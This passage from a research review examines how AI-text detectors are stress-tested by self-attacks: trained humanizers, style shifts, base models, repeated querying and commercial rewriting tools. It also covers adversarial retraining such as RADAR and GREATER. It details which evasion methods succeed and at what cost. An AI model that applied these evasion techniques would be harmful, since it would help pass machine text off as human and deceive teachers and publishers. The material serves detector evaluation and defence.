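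The table shows how the texts changed. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and a higher reading-ease score means simpler text.

| Generator | Evaded, up to ten tries | Average words | Word variety | Repeated three-word sequences | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1 of 66 | 551 | 0.48 | 4% | 42 |
| All weights, β = 0.05 | 65 of 66 | 374 | 0.41 | 11% | 53 |
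| All weights, β = 0.10 | 53 of 66 | 434 | 0.33 | 21% | 52 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 53 of 66 | 559 | 0.38 | 11% | 58 |
| LoRA, β = 0.05 | 6 of 66 | 554 | 0.45 | 6% | 48 |
| LoRA, β = 0.10 | 0 of 66 | 557 | 0.47 | 5% | 44 |

The most evasive generator's texts were about a third shorter than the original Llama's, easier to read and more repetitive. Shorter texts normally have more varied words because there is less room to repeat common ones, so the real loss of variety is probably larger than measured. During training, this generator's texts became much shorter and its word choices much less random. Training seems to have narrowed its writing to a style that the surrogate misclassified.

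When all the weights were trained without a KL penalty, the generator repeated tokens endlessly. The penalty prevented this, but making it stronger didn't improve the text. At β = 0.10, the generator repeated itself about twice as much as at β = 0.05 and evaded the detector less often. Even a small move away from the original model can make the text worse. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

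LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, barely changed the text when a penalty was used. Without the penalty, the writing became simpler and more repetitive but no shorter.

The contest used detectors that SHADE had never trained against. The generator with all weights trained came sixth with a score of 0.320, and the LoRA generator without a penalty came seventh with 0.338. Lower scores are better, and the winner scored 0.144. Galat and Rizoiu took the first five places using prompts instead of training a generator. SHADE's generators had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the surrogate detector more than weaknesses that detectors share. Tommasel and Rodriguez didn't ask people to rate the texts, and they caution that text that evades detectors well isn't necessarily human-like.

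### What each quality measure misses

*StealthRL* applied several quality measures to the same attacks, which shows where the measures disagree. Embedding similarity turns two texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists. For entailment, a model estimates how likely each text is to follow from the other, and the score is the lower of the two estimates. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the finished text. GPT-5-nano rated writing quality from 1 to 5.

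| Text | Mean TPR at 1% FPR | Embedding similarity | Entailment | Perplexity | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine text | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 27 | – |
| Plain paraphrase | 28% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 25 | 3.8 |
| AuthorMist | 20% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 19 | 3.2 |
| StealthRL | 2% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 149 | 2.5 |
| Lookalike letters | 3% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 146 | 2.0 |

StealthRL's rewrites lost only slightly more meaning than a plain paraphrase when measured by embedding similarity, but most no longer matched the original when measured by entailment. During training, the generator was rewarded for embedding similarity but not for entailment, so the similarity score is a poor check on whether its rewrites preserved meaning.

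In Zheng's experiment with the Chinese rewriting system DIAL, human ratings changed more than embedding similarity. Between the second-strongest and the strongest setting, similarity to the source fell only from 0.935 to 0.928, while the average human rating for preserved content fell from 4.08 to 3.68 out of 5. The four raters were native speakers who didn't know which setting they were rating.

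Perplexity is easy to misread because researchers use it in two ways. Nicks and colleagues measured how well the generator predicts human text, which tests the model rather than the text it writes. *StealthRL* measured how predictable the finished text is. Lower perplexity in the finished text isn't always better. AuthorMist's rewrites had lower perplexity than the original texts but a worse quality rating than plain paraphrases, and in Zheng's data, human texts had an average perplexity of 16.5, compared with 10.7 for machine texts.

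Text with lookalike letters had almost the same perplexity as StealthRL's rewrites, but for a different reason. It looks nearly normal on screen, while a language model receives unfamiliar characters. GPT-5-nano's low rating of these texts may therefore differ from a person's.

None of these measures checks individual facts. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used a purpose-written program to look for changed numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers. Depending on the humanizer, 35% to 65% of the 20 texts that contained such details had at least one changed or missing. Many of the changes were harmless, because the quoted phrases were often sample lines or rhetorical questions rather than somebody's words. When only numbers and names were counted, the range was 11% to 58%.

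A model judge can miss such changes too. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the source text says that London's Metropolitan Police faced criticism in 2016 for using photos of knife-crime victims in training. After ten rounds of rewriting, the date was November 2018. The source also describes officers from another force building an offensive sandcastle, and the rewrite added that they had been caught on film. GPT-5-nano still gave the rewrite 9 out of 10 for preserving meaning, and GPTZero and Pangram both rated it 100% human.

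Model judges may also prefer machine writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found stories by people and by language models about equally good, while a model judge consistently favoured the models' stories. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar preference for machine-written summaries, which was stronger when the summaries shared less wording with the human ones.

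This bias could make an attack seem to damage the text more than it does, because a successful rewrite reads less like machine text. GPT-4o gave the output of Pangram's trained humanizer a low fluency rating, but that rating may be biased because GPT-4o had probably written the originals as well.

Human judges come closest to measuring what an attacker needs, but they are expensive and often disagree. Which text they prefer can also depend on the question they are asked. Zheng's raters found the strongest rewrites more human-like than the second-strongest, but less fluent and less faithful. An attacker might accept that trade-off in a product review but not in a chemistry report.

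### When the quality limit is too strict

A developer can also restrict the generator so tightly that it can't evade the detector. SHADE's LoRA generator with β = 0.10, for example, never evaded the surrogate. Its texts were almost the same length as the original Llama's and nearly as varied, so reporting these measures next to the evasion rate would show that the generator had hardly changed.

A limit on the finished text can have the same effect. If a developer counts an evasion only when the rewrite's perplexity is no higher than the original's, the average human text in Zheng's data would fail the test. The limit would be especially misleading for a statistical detector, which flags text mainly for being predictable, because the generator would have to evade it without making the text less predictable.

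One safeguard is to have people rewrite some of the same machine texts and apply the limit to the results. If the limit rejects many of these rewrites, it is too strict.

The right limit also depends on the adversary. In their main experiments, Nicks and colleagues used a perplexity limit that would exclude the generator that lowered RoBERTa-large's AUROC to 0.28. A company selling a humanizer to students might insist on such a limit, but someone posting fake comments might use that generator anyway.

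### Reporting evasion and quality together

No single limit on quality loss suits every adversary, so a fair report shows how evasion changes with text quality. The developer trains or runs the attack at several strengths and plots the evasion rate against a quality measure for each. Readers can then decide how much damage to the text their own adversary would tolerate.

In Zheng's results, evasion of the training detector rose from 30% at the weakest of DIAL's five settings to 95% at the strongest, while embedding similarity fell from 0.948 to 0.928. Translating the texts into English and back evaded the detector 83% of the time, with a similarity of 0.852. DIAL's strongest setting therefore did better than back-translation on both measures.

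Judging by text quality alone can also make a weak attack look strong. When Meng and colleagues tested several attacks on two improved detectors, DIPPER's rewrites had the best text quality but a low evasion rate. For reasons like this, *TH-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing evasion attacks, gives separate scores for evasion, text quality and computing requirements.

A plot of evasion against text quality can look different depending on the quality measure. *StealthRL* uses embedding similarity and marks 0.90 as the lowest acceptable value. Its own attack scores 0.901, just above that threshold. If the plot used entailment instead, the attack would be far behind every other one in the comparison. A developer should therefore use at least two quality measures, including one not used in training.

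Evasion and quality also need to be measured on the same texts. In a smaller test that *StealthRL* used to choose its final settings, rewrites had a quality rating of 4.1 and a perplexity of 32, compared with 2.5 and 149 in the full test. The three detectors used in both tests caught 5% of the rewrites in the smaller test and 0.2% in the full one. Combining the smaller test's quality with the full test's evasion would therefore describe a result that neither test produced. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ.

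Separate averages for evasion and quality, even from the same test, don't show how many rewrites both evade the detector and remain usable. If 60 of 100 rewrites evade the detector and 60 are good enough to use, anywhere from 20 to 60 could do both. A real attacker needs rewrites that do both, so the developer should count them directly by having people read the ones that evaded the detector.

SHADE chose among its ten tries by detector score alone. A student would probably choose the best-written version that passed, even if another had a lower detector score.

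## Ways of evading detection that the test leaves out

A self-attack tests a detector against one way of evading it, such as the trained humanizer in *DAMAGE*. People trying to evade a detector can also write in an unusual form, use a model that writes more like a person, keep trying until a text passes, or buy a humanizer. Against commercial detectors, some of these methods have worked far better than Pangram's trained humanizer did, and others have barely worked. Most of the tests used later versions of Pangram, so they don't show how the *DAMAGE* detector would have performed.

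### Writing the detector doesn't expect

In 2026 the news site Indicator audited Pangram by manually searching for weaknesses. Early tests showed that Pangram labeled machine-written text as human if the text rhymed or repeated itself. Using this weakness, the auditor got Pangram to label 86% of 588 adversarial samples as human. Slightly changing the word order of a short passage could also reverse Pangram's verdict.

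The 86% success rate came from an attack aimed at a known weak spot, so it doesn't estimate how often Pangram misses adversarial text in general. The auditor was "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram held up, but more worried about people treating a detector's verdict as final proof. Even a detector that is hard to fool with an ordinary essay can be easy to fool with a poem. That weakness would be little help to a student submitting a lab report, but it could matter to a magazine that accepts poetry.

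Pangram's trained humanizer was very unlikely to find the detector's weakness on rhyming verse, because it learned from rewrites of essays. An attack that directly rewards low detector scores might produce rhyme by chance, but a penalty for drifting from the original model would discourage it. The limits that keep an attack's text usable as an essay also hide weaknesses in detecting other kinds of writing.

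Research detectors have a similar problem. Galat and Rizoiu prompted a model to write in early-twentieth-century English or as a modernist stream of consciousness, and this evaded detection up to 50 times as often as earlier methods. Giving the model human texts to imitate failed completely. They conclude that the successful texts evaded detection because they were unlike the writing the detectors had learned to judge, not because they resembled the human texts in the test.

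Even a change of vocabulary may be enough to evade a detector. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a study presented that May at a leading security conference, probably the one that Indicator mentions as a reason for its audit. The researchers took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. The detectors missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI-written papers and wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human-written ones. Two detectors did well but became much less reliable when the researchers asked the models for more complex vocabulary.

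The finding seems to conflict with *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, where abstracts with more long and academic words tended to get higher scores from Pangram and GPTZero. But that correlation covers both human-written and machine-written abstracts, while the security researchers deliberately changed machine-written text. The two studies may also have used different detectors. A developer who knows which words usually accompany a high score still can't tell which changes in wording would lower it.

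### Models that write more like people

Training models on human writing has produced the most striking evasion results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers from leading creative-writing programmes with language models. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. When the models had only instructions and examples, Pangram flagged 97% of their excerpts and GPTZero 91%.

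The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts and GPTZero flagged none. Neither flagged any of the human writers' excerpts. The threshold was 0.9, so the detectors might have caught some of the missed excerpts at the 0.5 used in *DAMAGE*. But at 0.9 they still caught nearly all the excerpts from the models that were only prompted.

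The training didn't use a detector. Readers from the creative-writing programmes had strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, but after fine-tuning they were slightly more likely to choose the machine's excerpt for quality (an estimated probability of 58%). Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned an OpenAI model, and 97% of its excerpts got past Pangram. This makes it less likely that Pangram's self-attack did so little damage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service prevented a large change of style. The training texts may be a better explanation, since Pangram's model learned to imitate other humanizers while Chakrabarty's models learned to imitate novelists. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the kind of writing and probably the version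 of Pangram. A developer could test the explanation by fine-tuning one copy of a model on humanizer output and another on human essays.

Another way to evade detection is to use a base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPTZero and Pangram rated text from base models as overwhelmingly human. The newer Pangram 4 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) had Claude Opus 5 produce texts that took most of their wording from a base model or from material supplied with the task. Pangram 4 gave these texts an average AI score of 0.24, compared with 0.77 for texts Claude wrote in its own words. The method cost up to 30 times as much per text.

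According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram acknowledges that base-model text is outside its detector's scope. Emi has written that the company would rather exclude gibberish produced by humanizers than try to detect it. Stating such limits is reasonable, but a teacher who sees the label "human" can't tell whether the text is outside the detector's scope.

Language models can sometimes evade detection by imitating an author's style, even without any training to do so. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three detectors had caught nearly everything the same models wrote from plain prompts.

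### Trying again until a text passes

Pangram gave each essay in its self-attack only one try, but someone with access to the detector can rewrite a text and check it again. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The trained humanizer's success rate was 6.8%. At that rate, 30% of essays would pass within five tries, 51% within ten and 76% within twenty.

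Real tries aren't independent, because some texts are easier to disguise than others. In the extreme case, the same 6.8% of essays might pass every time and the rest never, so ten tries would get no more essays past the detector than one.

Repeated tries get fewer passages past a detector when some passages are less likely to pass than others. Among Epoch AI's imitations, Pangram missed 1 of 99 fiction passages, 4 of 99 blog passages and 25 of 99 scientific ones. If every passage had the average 10% chance of passing, ten tries would get 66% of them through. With a separate rate for each genre, the figures would be about 10% for fiction, 34% for blog passages and 95% for scientific writing, or 46% overall. Even this is probably too high, because passages within a genre also differ. For example, Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific passages and 12% of Claude's.

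Repeated rewrites of one text also tend to resemble each other, so if the detector caught the first version by patterns typical of the model, it will probably catch the second. But someone who sees the detector's score for each version can learn from it, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

In a 2026 forum discussion, one user wrote that a coding agent (a language model that can run programs and use online services) could keep revising a text until Pangram no longer flagged it as AI-written. This is an anecdote, and the user didn't report how often the method failed.

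Dhingra and Pruthi tested repeated querying more carefully and found little benefit. They let Claude Opus 5 query Pangram 4 up to 15 times for each text, with 30 texts for each of four tasks. Pangram's average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. The starting score was below 1 mainly because in one task Claude answered questions from a document and borrowed heavily from its wording. For stories, the average fell from 1.00 to 0.96, and for answers to health questions it stayed at 1.00. With an independent 6.8% chance of success on each of 15 tries, about 65% of the texts would have passed.

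The texts also got worse on average. The health answers' quality score fell from 0.70 to 0.58, so Claude gave up accuracy or completeness and still didn't evade the detector. Dhingra and Pruthi note that Pangram's own technical report also found this kind of attack ineffective. Asking Claude to avoid the usual signs of AI prose didn't help either, and the detector's average score rose to 0.82.

The agent's failure doesn't show that a trained attack would fail. Claude could react to 15 scores, but its weights stayed the same, whereas a self-attack can use thousands of scores to change how a model writes. Training also works well with repeated tries, and SHADE had a higher success rate when it was allowed up to ten. Repeated tries help most when a fair share of texts already pass. If each try had a 0.1% chance of success, ten independent tries would get only about 1% of texts through.

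### Commercial humanizers

Someone who can't train a model can pay for a humanizer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one called Undetectable AI. Gemini 3 Flash produced three rewrites of each of 642 scientific abstracts, and Undetectable AI then reworked them. For abstracts first published between 2013 and 2015, humanizing raised Pangram 3.2's miss rate from 19% to 98.5% and GPTZero's from 44% to 96%. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from those years.

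Pangram had reported catching 90.3% of this humanizer's output in August 2025. The humanizer may have improved, or scientific abstracts may be unusually hard for the detector. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a good result against a named humanizer may mean little a year later.

We don't know how many of the humanized abstracts a scientist could use, because the researchers didn't check whether the abstracts kept their original meaning. On average, the humanizer lengthened the texts from 180 to 229 words and made their vocabulary less varied.

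Other tests are much more favourable to Pangram. It held up well against StealthGPT in the comparison by Jabarian and Imas. The company also says that in a test by computer scientists at the University of Maryland, its detector was 99.3% accurate on humanized and paraphrased text and did better than any other detector.

Pangram 4 also withstood some of the attacks that researchers have used on other detectors. When Dhingra and Pruthi paraphrased Claude's texts with DIPPER, the average score stayed at 0.77. Xu and colleagues' humanizer lowered the average to 0.52 after five rounds of rewriting, but made many of the texts useless. When the task was to answer from a document, the share of responses that met the request and were fully supported by the document fell from 82% to under 3%.

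These results are compatible because they involve different humanizers, texts and versions of Pangram. The company later said that Pangram 3.2, the version that did so badly on the abstracts, caught only half as many humanized texts as its successor. A school that uses version 4 therefore can't assume that the 98.5% miss rate still applies, or that the detector would catch text rewritten by Undetectable AI just because it caught text rewritten by DIPPER.

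### Other models, with no attempt at evasion

Switching to another language model can get text past a detector even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its main points and then write a new abstract from those points. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 scored 400 rewrites from each version, and 5,000 human abstracts for comparison.

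Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the human abstracts. Its miss rate on the rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human, which favors Pangram. Newer models' rewrites weren't consistently harder to catch. Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

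Detection was difficult partly because the models were rewriting human work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that, before any humanizing, Pangram 3.2 missed 36% of the older abstracts that Gemini had only polished, but under 3% of those Gemini had written from the full article. This can't explain the gap between GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, because both models rewrote the same 400 abstracts under the same instructions.

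Differences in how well a detector catches each model's text matter for a self-attack because the developer has to choose a model to train. Pangram chose GPT-4o, whose text its detector already detected well. Before any training, an attack on version 3.3.2 using rewrites of scientific abstracts would succeed 6.5% of the time if it started from GPT-5 and about 80% of the time if it started from Muse-Glimmer.

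## Retraining the detector on attacks that worked

After a successful attack, the developer has machine-written texts that the detector classified as human. The obvious fix is to add them to the training data, labeled as machine-written, and retrain. The developer then attacks the retrained detector and can repeat the cycle for as long as new attacks work. Pangram could have retrained its detector on the 136 essays that its trained humanizer got past it, but Masrour and colleagues stopped after the test.

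The developer should keep the texts from earlier attacks in the training data, or the detector may become weak against them again. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes this kind of cycle for a classifier of chatbot replies. The classifier trained on replies from every earlier attacker. Each new attacker started from the original language model, because early attackers often fooled the classifier with clumsy sentences and were then hard to train to write fluently again.

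### RADAR

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) built the cycle into the detector's training. They had a language model continue the openings of 160,000 web pages, so that each human text had a machine-written counterpart. A paraphraser rewrote the machine texts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for rewrites that the detector scored as human. The detector then trained on the human texts, the original machine texts and the new rewrites. The paraphraser and detector took turns training, as in a generative adversarial network, until the detector stopped improving on separate validation texts.

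The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight small language models and four kinds of writing.

| Machine text | RADAR | OpenAI's classifier | Log rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

RADAR did slightly worse than the other two detectors on ordinary machine text and much better on paraphrased text. The result on GPT-3.5's paraphrases is more useful, because RADAR had not trained on that model's rewrites. But GPT-3.5 was only told to make the text sound more human and had not learned from RADAR's scores, so the experiment doesn't show how the finished detector would do against a new attack trained to fool it.

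RADAR's results varied widely in later tests. It held up best in the experiments by Pedrotti and colleagues, who trained Llama to write more like human journalists. At a 5% FPR, RADAR caught 76% of the resulting news articles, far more than MAGE did. At a 1% FPR, it caught 62%, down from 93% before the attack. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest that RADAR's training against a paraphraser may explain why it held up, but they didn't test this. On scientific abstracts, RADAR was close to useless even before any attack, with a macro F1 of 0.38.

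RADAR did much worse against attacks that used a detector's scores. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* reports a significant drop in RADAR's detection rate. Wang and colleagues trained a paraphraser on RADAR's scores, and it got almost all texts past RADAR. RADAR had missed many of those texts before the attack, but its AUROC also fell, from about 0.92 to within 0.1 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On the student essays that Masrour and colleagues collected, RADAR did badly even when nobody had humanized the text. At its default threshold, it caught 71% of the machine-written essays but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of human essays, it caught 3% of the machine-written ones. RADAR had trained on short continuations of web pages, written by small models, and training against a paraphraser evidently didn't prepare it for essays by newer chatbots.

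### GREATER

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, describe GREATER, in which the attacker swaps individual words instead of rewriting the whole text. A separate open model estimates which words most affect the detector's classification and suggests replacements. The attacker tries these one at a time, querying the detector after each swap. Once the detector classifies the text as human-written, the attacker undoes any swaps that weren't needed.

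In every training step, the attacker updates its estimates of which words matter and alters a batch of texts, then the detector trains on the originals and the altered versions. The detector therefore starts with easy examples and gets harder ones as both improve.

Li and colleagues compared GREATER with other ways of training the same small detector. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded, counting only machine-written texts that the detector had flagged before the attack.

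| What the detector trained on | Small edits | Paraphrasing | GREATER's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 35% | 71% | 97% |
| Edited texts | 5% | 55% | 87% |
| Paraphrased texts | 32% | 6% | 84% |
| RADAR's method | 19% | 2% | 71% |
| GREATER | 9% | 3% | 46% |

Training the detector on a fixed set of edited or paraphrased texts worked well against the same kind of attack but much less well against the others. GREATER's defence worked against a wider range of attacks, reducing the average success rate across all 17 in the comparison from 45.2% to 5.5%.

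GREATER's own attack, the one the detector had trained against, still succeeded 46% of the time, while the other 16 attacks succeeded only 3% of the time on average. The overall average of 5.5% therefore badly understates the risk from an attacker who uses the strongest method available. These rates cover only machine-written text, so they don't show whether the defence made the detector flag more human writing.

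The defence did make the attack more expensive, raising the average number of queries from 63 to 191. At Pangram's list price of about five cents a passage, as quoted by Xu and colleagues, the cost would rise from about $3 to $10 per text. The altered text may be too garbled to justify that cost. In the paper's example, the attack changes "Battle of Amiens" to "Exam of Amiens" and "World War I" to "World Part I".

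Both methods seem to need plenty of training data. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) used them to train detectors on very few examples. With both methods, the detectors' performance fell close to chance under a humanizing attack that was new to them.

### The cost in false positives

Retraining can also make a detector flag more human text. The more the texts that evaded the detector resemble human writing, the harder it is to raise their scores without raising the scores of some human texts.

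When Pangram's researchers added humanized text to their training data, the share of human essays that the detector wrongly flagged at the default threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.27% to about 3.4%.

Masrour and colleagues then varied which humanized texts they added. The first row of the table shows their final detector.

| Humanized training texts | Humanized machine essays caught | Human essays flagged | Caught at 5% FPR |
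|---|---|---|---|
| Best tools, human and machine originals | 97.47% | 3.47% | 98.26% |
| All tools, human and machine originals | 98.93% | 6.00% | 98.92% |
| Best tools, machine originals only | 95.60% | 3.2% | 96.83% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 750 texts of each kind. If that is right, the detector trained on all the tools caught 11 more humanized essays and wrongly flagged 19 more human ones. That is a bad trade for a university, where human essays probably far outnumber humanized ones. Many of the extra tools produced clumsy text, and a detector that learns to associate clumsy sentences with machines may also flag people who write that way.

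However, in the last column, where the FPR is fixed at 5%, the detector trained on all the tools did as well as the final one, or slightly better. A higher threshold might therefore have removed most of its disadvantage. The experiment doesn't show whether this would also work at the much lower FPR that a commercial detector needs.

The other choice was to label human essays as human even after a humanizer had rewritten them, although Masrour and colleagues concede that such text could be called AI-generated. If every humanized text in the training data had originally been written by a machine, the detector could learn to recognise the humanizer and ignore the underlying text.

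Without the humanized human essays in its training data, the detector caught 95.60% of humanized machine essays, down from 97.47%, with almost no change in false positives. This suggests that including them helped, but it doesn't show that "human" was the better label for them, because the researchers didn't try the opposite label.

Duan and colleagues instead train their detector to treat rewritten human texts as machine-written, and Hu and colleagues count paraphrased human text as AI text in one of their tests. The right label depends on what users want the detector to flag. The tools in Pangram's top tier include Grammarly, which many students use to correct their English. A teacher looking for chatbot-written essays wouldn't want to accuse those students, but a publisher that bans all AI editing might want to flag the same text.

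The same problem would arise if Pangram retrained its detector on the 136 essays from its own attack. All of them were machine-written, so the detector could learn to flag anything the trained humanizer had rewritten. To follow its earlier method, Pangram would also have to run human essays through that humanizer and label the results human.

### The dispute over repeated rounds

Nicks and colleagues doubt that retraining can make a detector permanently robust, because they think an attacker can fine-tune a generator against any new detector and force the developer to build another. They conclude that robust detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings". Their experiments don't test this, however, because none of the detectors changed in response to an attack.

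But the developer doesn't have to make evasion impossible, because most people may eventually give up if each new attack costs more than the last or produces worse text. A student won't pay hundreds of dollars to disguise one essay, and a humanizer company can't sell rewrites that its customers have to repair by hand. The developer also has an advantage after release, because a school that keeps old essays can recheck them with the retrained detector.

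To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run several rounds in which the attacker and detector both adapt. After each round, they would record the resources the attacker used to reach a given evasion rate and how usable the evading texts were. They would keep the FPR fixed so that the detector couldn't improve just by flagging more text. Nicks and colleagues would be largely right if the attacker needed about the same resources each round. If the attacker needed more each time, retraining could at least make evasion impractical for some attackers.

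Zhou, He and Sun (2024) measured part of this over ten rounds in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*. Their attack replaces up to 40% of a text's words, using the detector's gradients and a measure of perplexity to choose them. After each round, they trained the detector on the altered texts and attacked the new version. The last column of the table shows the time per attempt divided by the success rate.

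| Round | Attack success | Seconds per attempt | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 40.8% | 30 | 74 |
| 8 | 9.5% | 33 | 353 |
| 10 | 14.9% | 32 | 215 |

Retraining barely helped at first, and the attack still worked 95% of the time in the third round. By the eighth round, each successful attack took about 38 times as much computing time as in the first, but that was still only six minutes, and the success rate then rose again. Zhou and colleagues consider even the improved detector impractical for real use.

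The detector may have improved partly by flagging more human texts as AI-written. Zhou and colleagues don't list false positives for each round, but by a rough estimate from their other figures, the share of human texts wrongly flagged appears to have risen from 2–4% in the first round to about 10% in the eighth. They also don't report text quality for each round, so the later evading texts could be better or worse than the early ones.

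The attacker in this experiment also used only word swaps. It chose new words for each version of the detector, but the detector could still specialise in recognising swapped words. A real attacker whose success rate had dropped to 10% would probably try another method, such as training a paraphraser.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) gives the attacker more freedom. In each turn of its simulated contest, the detector trains on all the machine text from earlier turns, and the attacker then writes a new prompt telling a language model how to rewrite text to evade the detector. The model's weights don't change, so this is still not a repeated self-attack. Nobody appears to have published a test that pits a newly trained generator against a retrained detector over several rounds and measures cost, text quality and false positives in each.

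### Why a retrained detector needs a new attack

Suppose Pangram retrained its detector on the 136 essays, and the new version caught all of them. This would show very little, because the detector would have been trained on the correct labels for those same essays. Testing it on 2,000 new essays from the same humanizer would be only slightly better. The detector might have become more robust in general, or it might just have learned to recognise patterns in the writing of one fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o.

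To test whether the repair works against more than the old humanizer, someone has to train a new generator on the retrained detector's output. The new attack should have at least as large a budget as the old one, and preferably a different starting model and training method. If it gets as many essays past the detector as the first attack did, at the same false positive rate and with text of similar quality, the repair worked only against the old humanizer.

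Ideally, people outside the company should design the new attack. Developers tend to train against the attacks they have thought of, and are likely to think of the same ones when they test. Hu and colleagues trained RADAR against a paraphraser and tested it mostly on paraphrases. In their acknowledgements, they thank James Sanders and Jonathon Hartley for providing examples that weaken RADAR's detection.

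The developer should eventually train on the outsiders' texts too, but the next version of the detector will then need to be tested with a new attack. Outside testers can make this easier by keeping some of their methods and texts private until the developer has finalized both the detector and its threshold.
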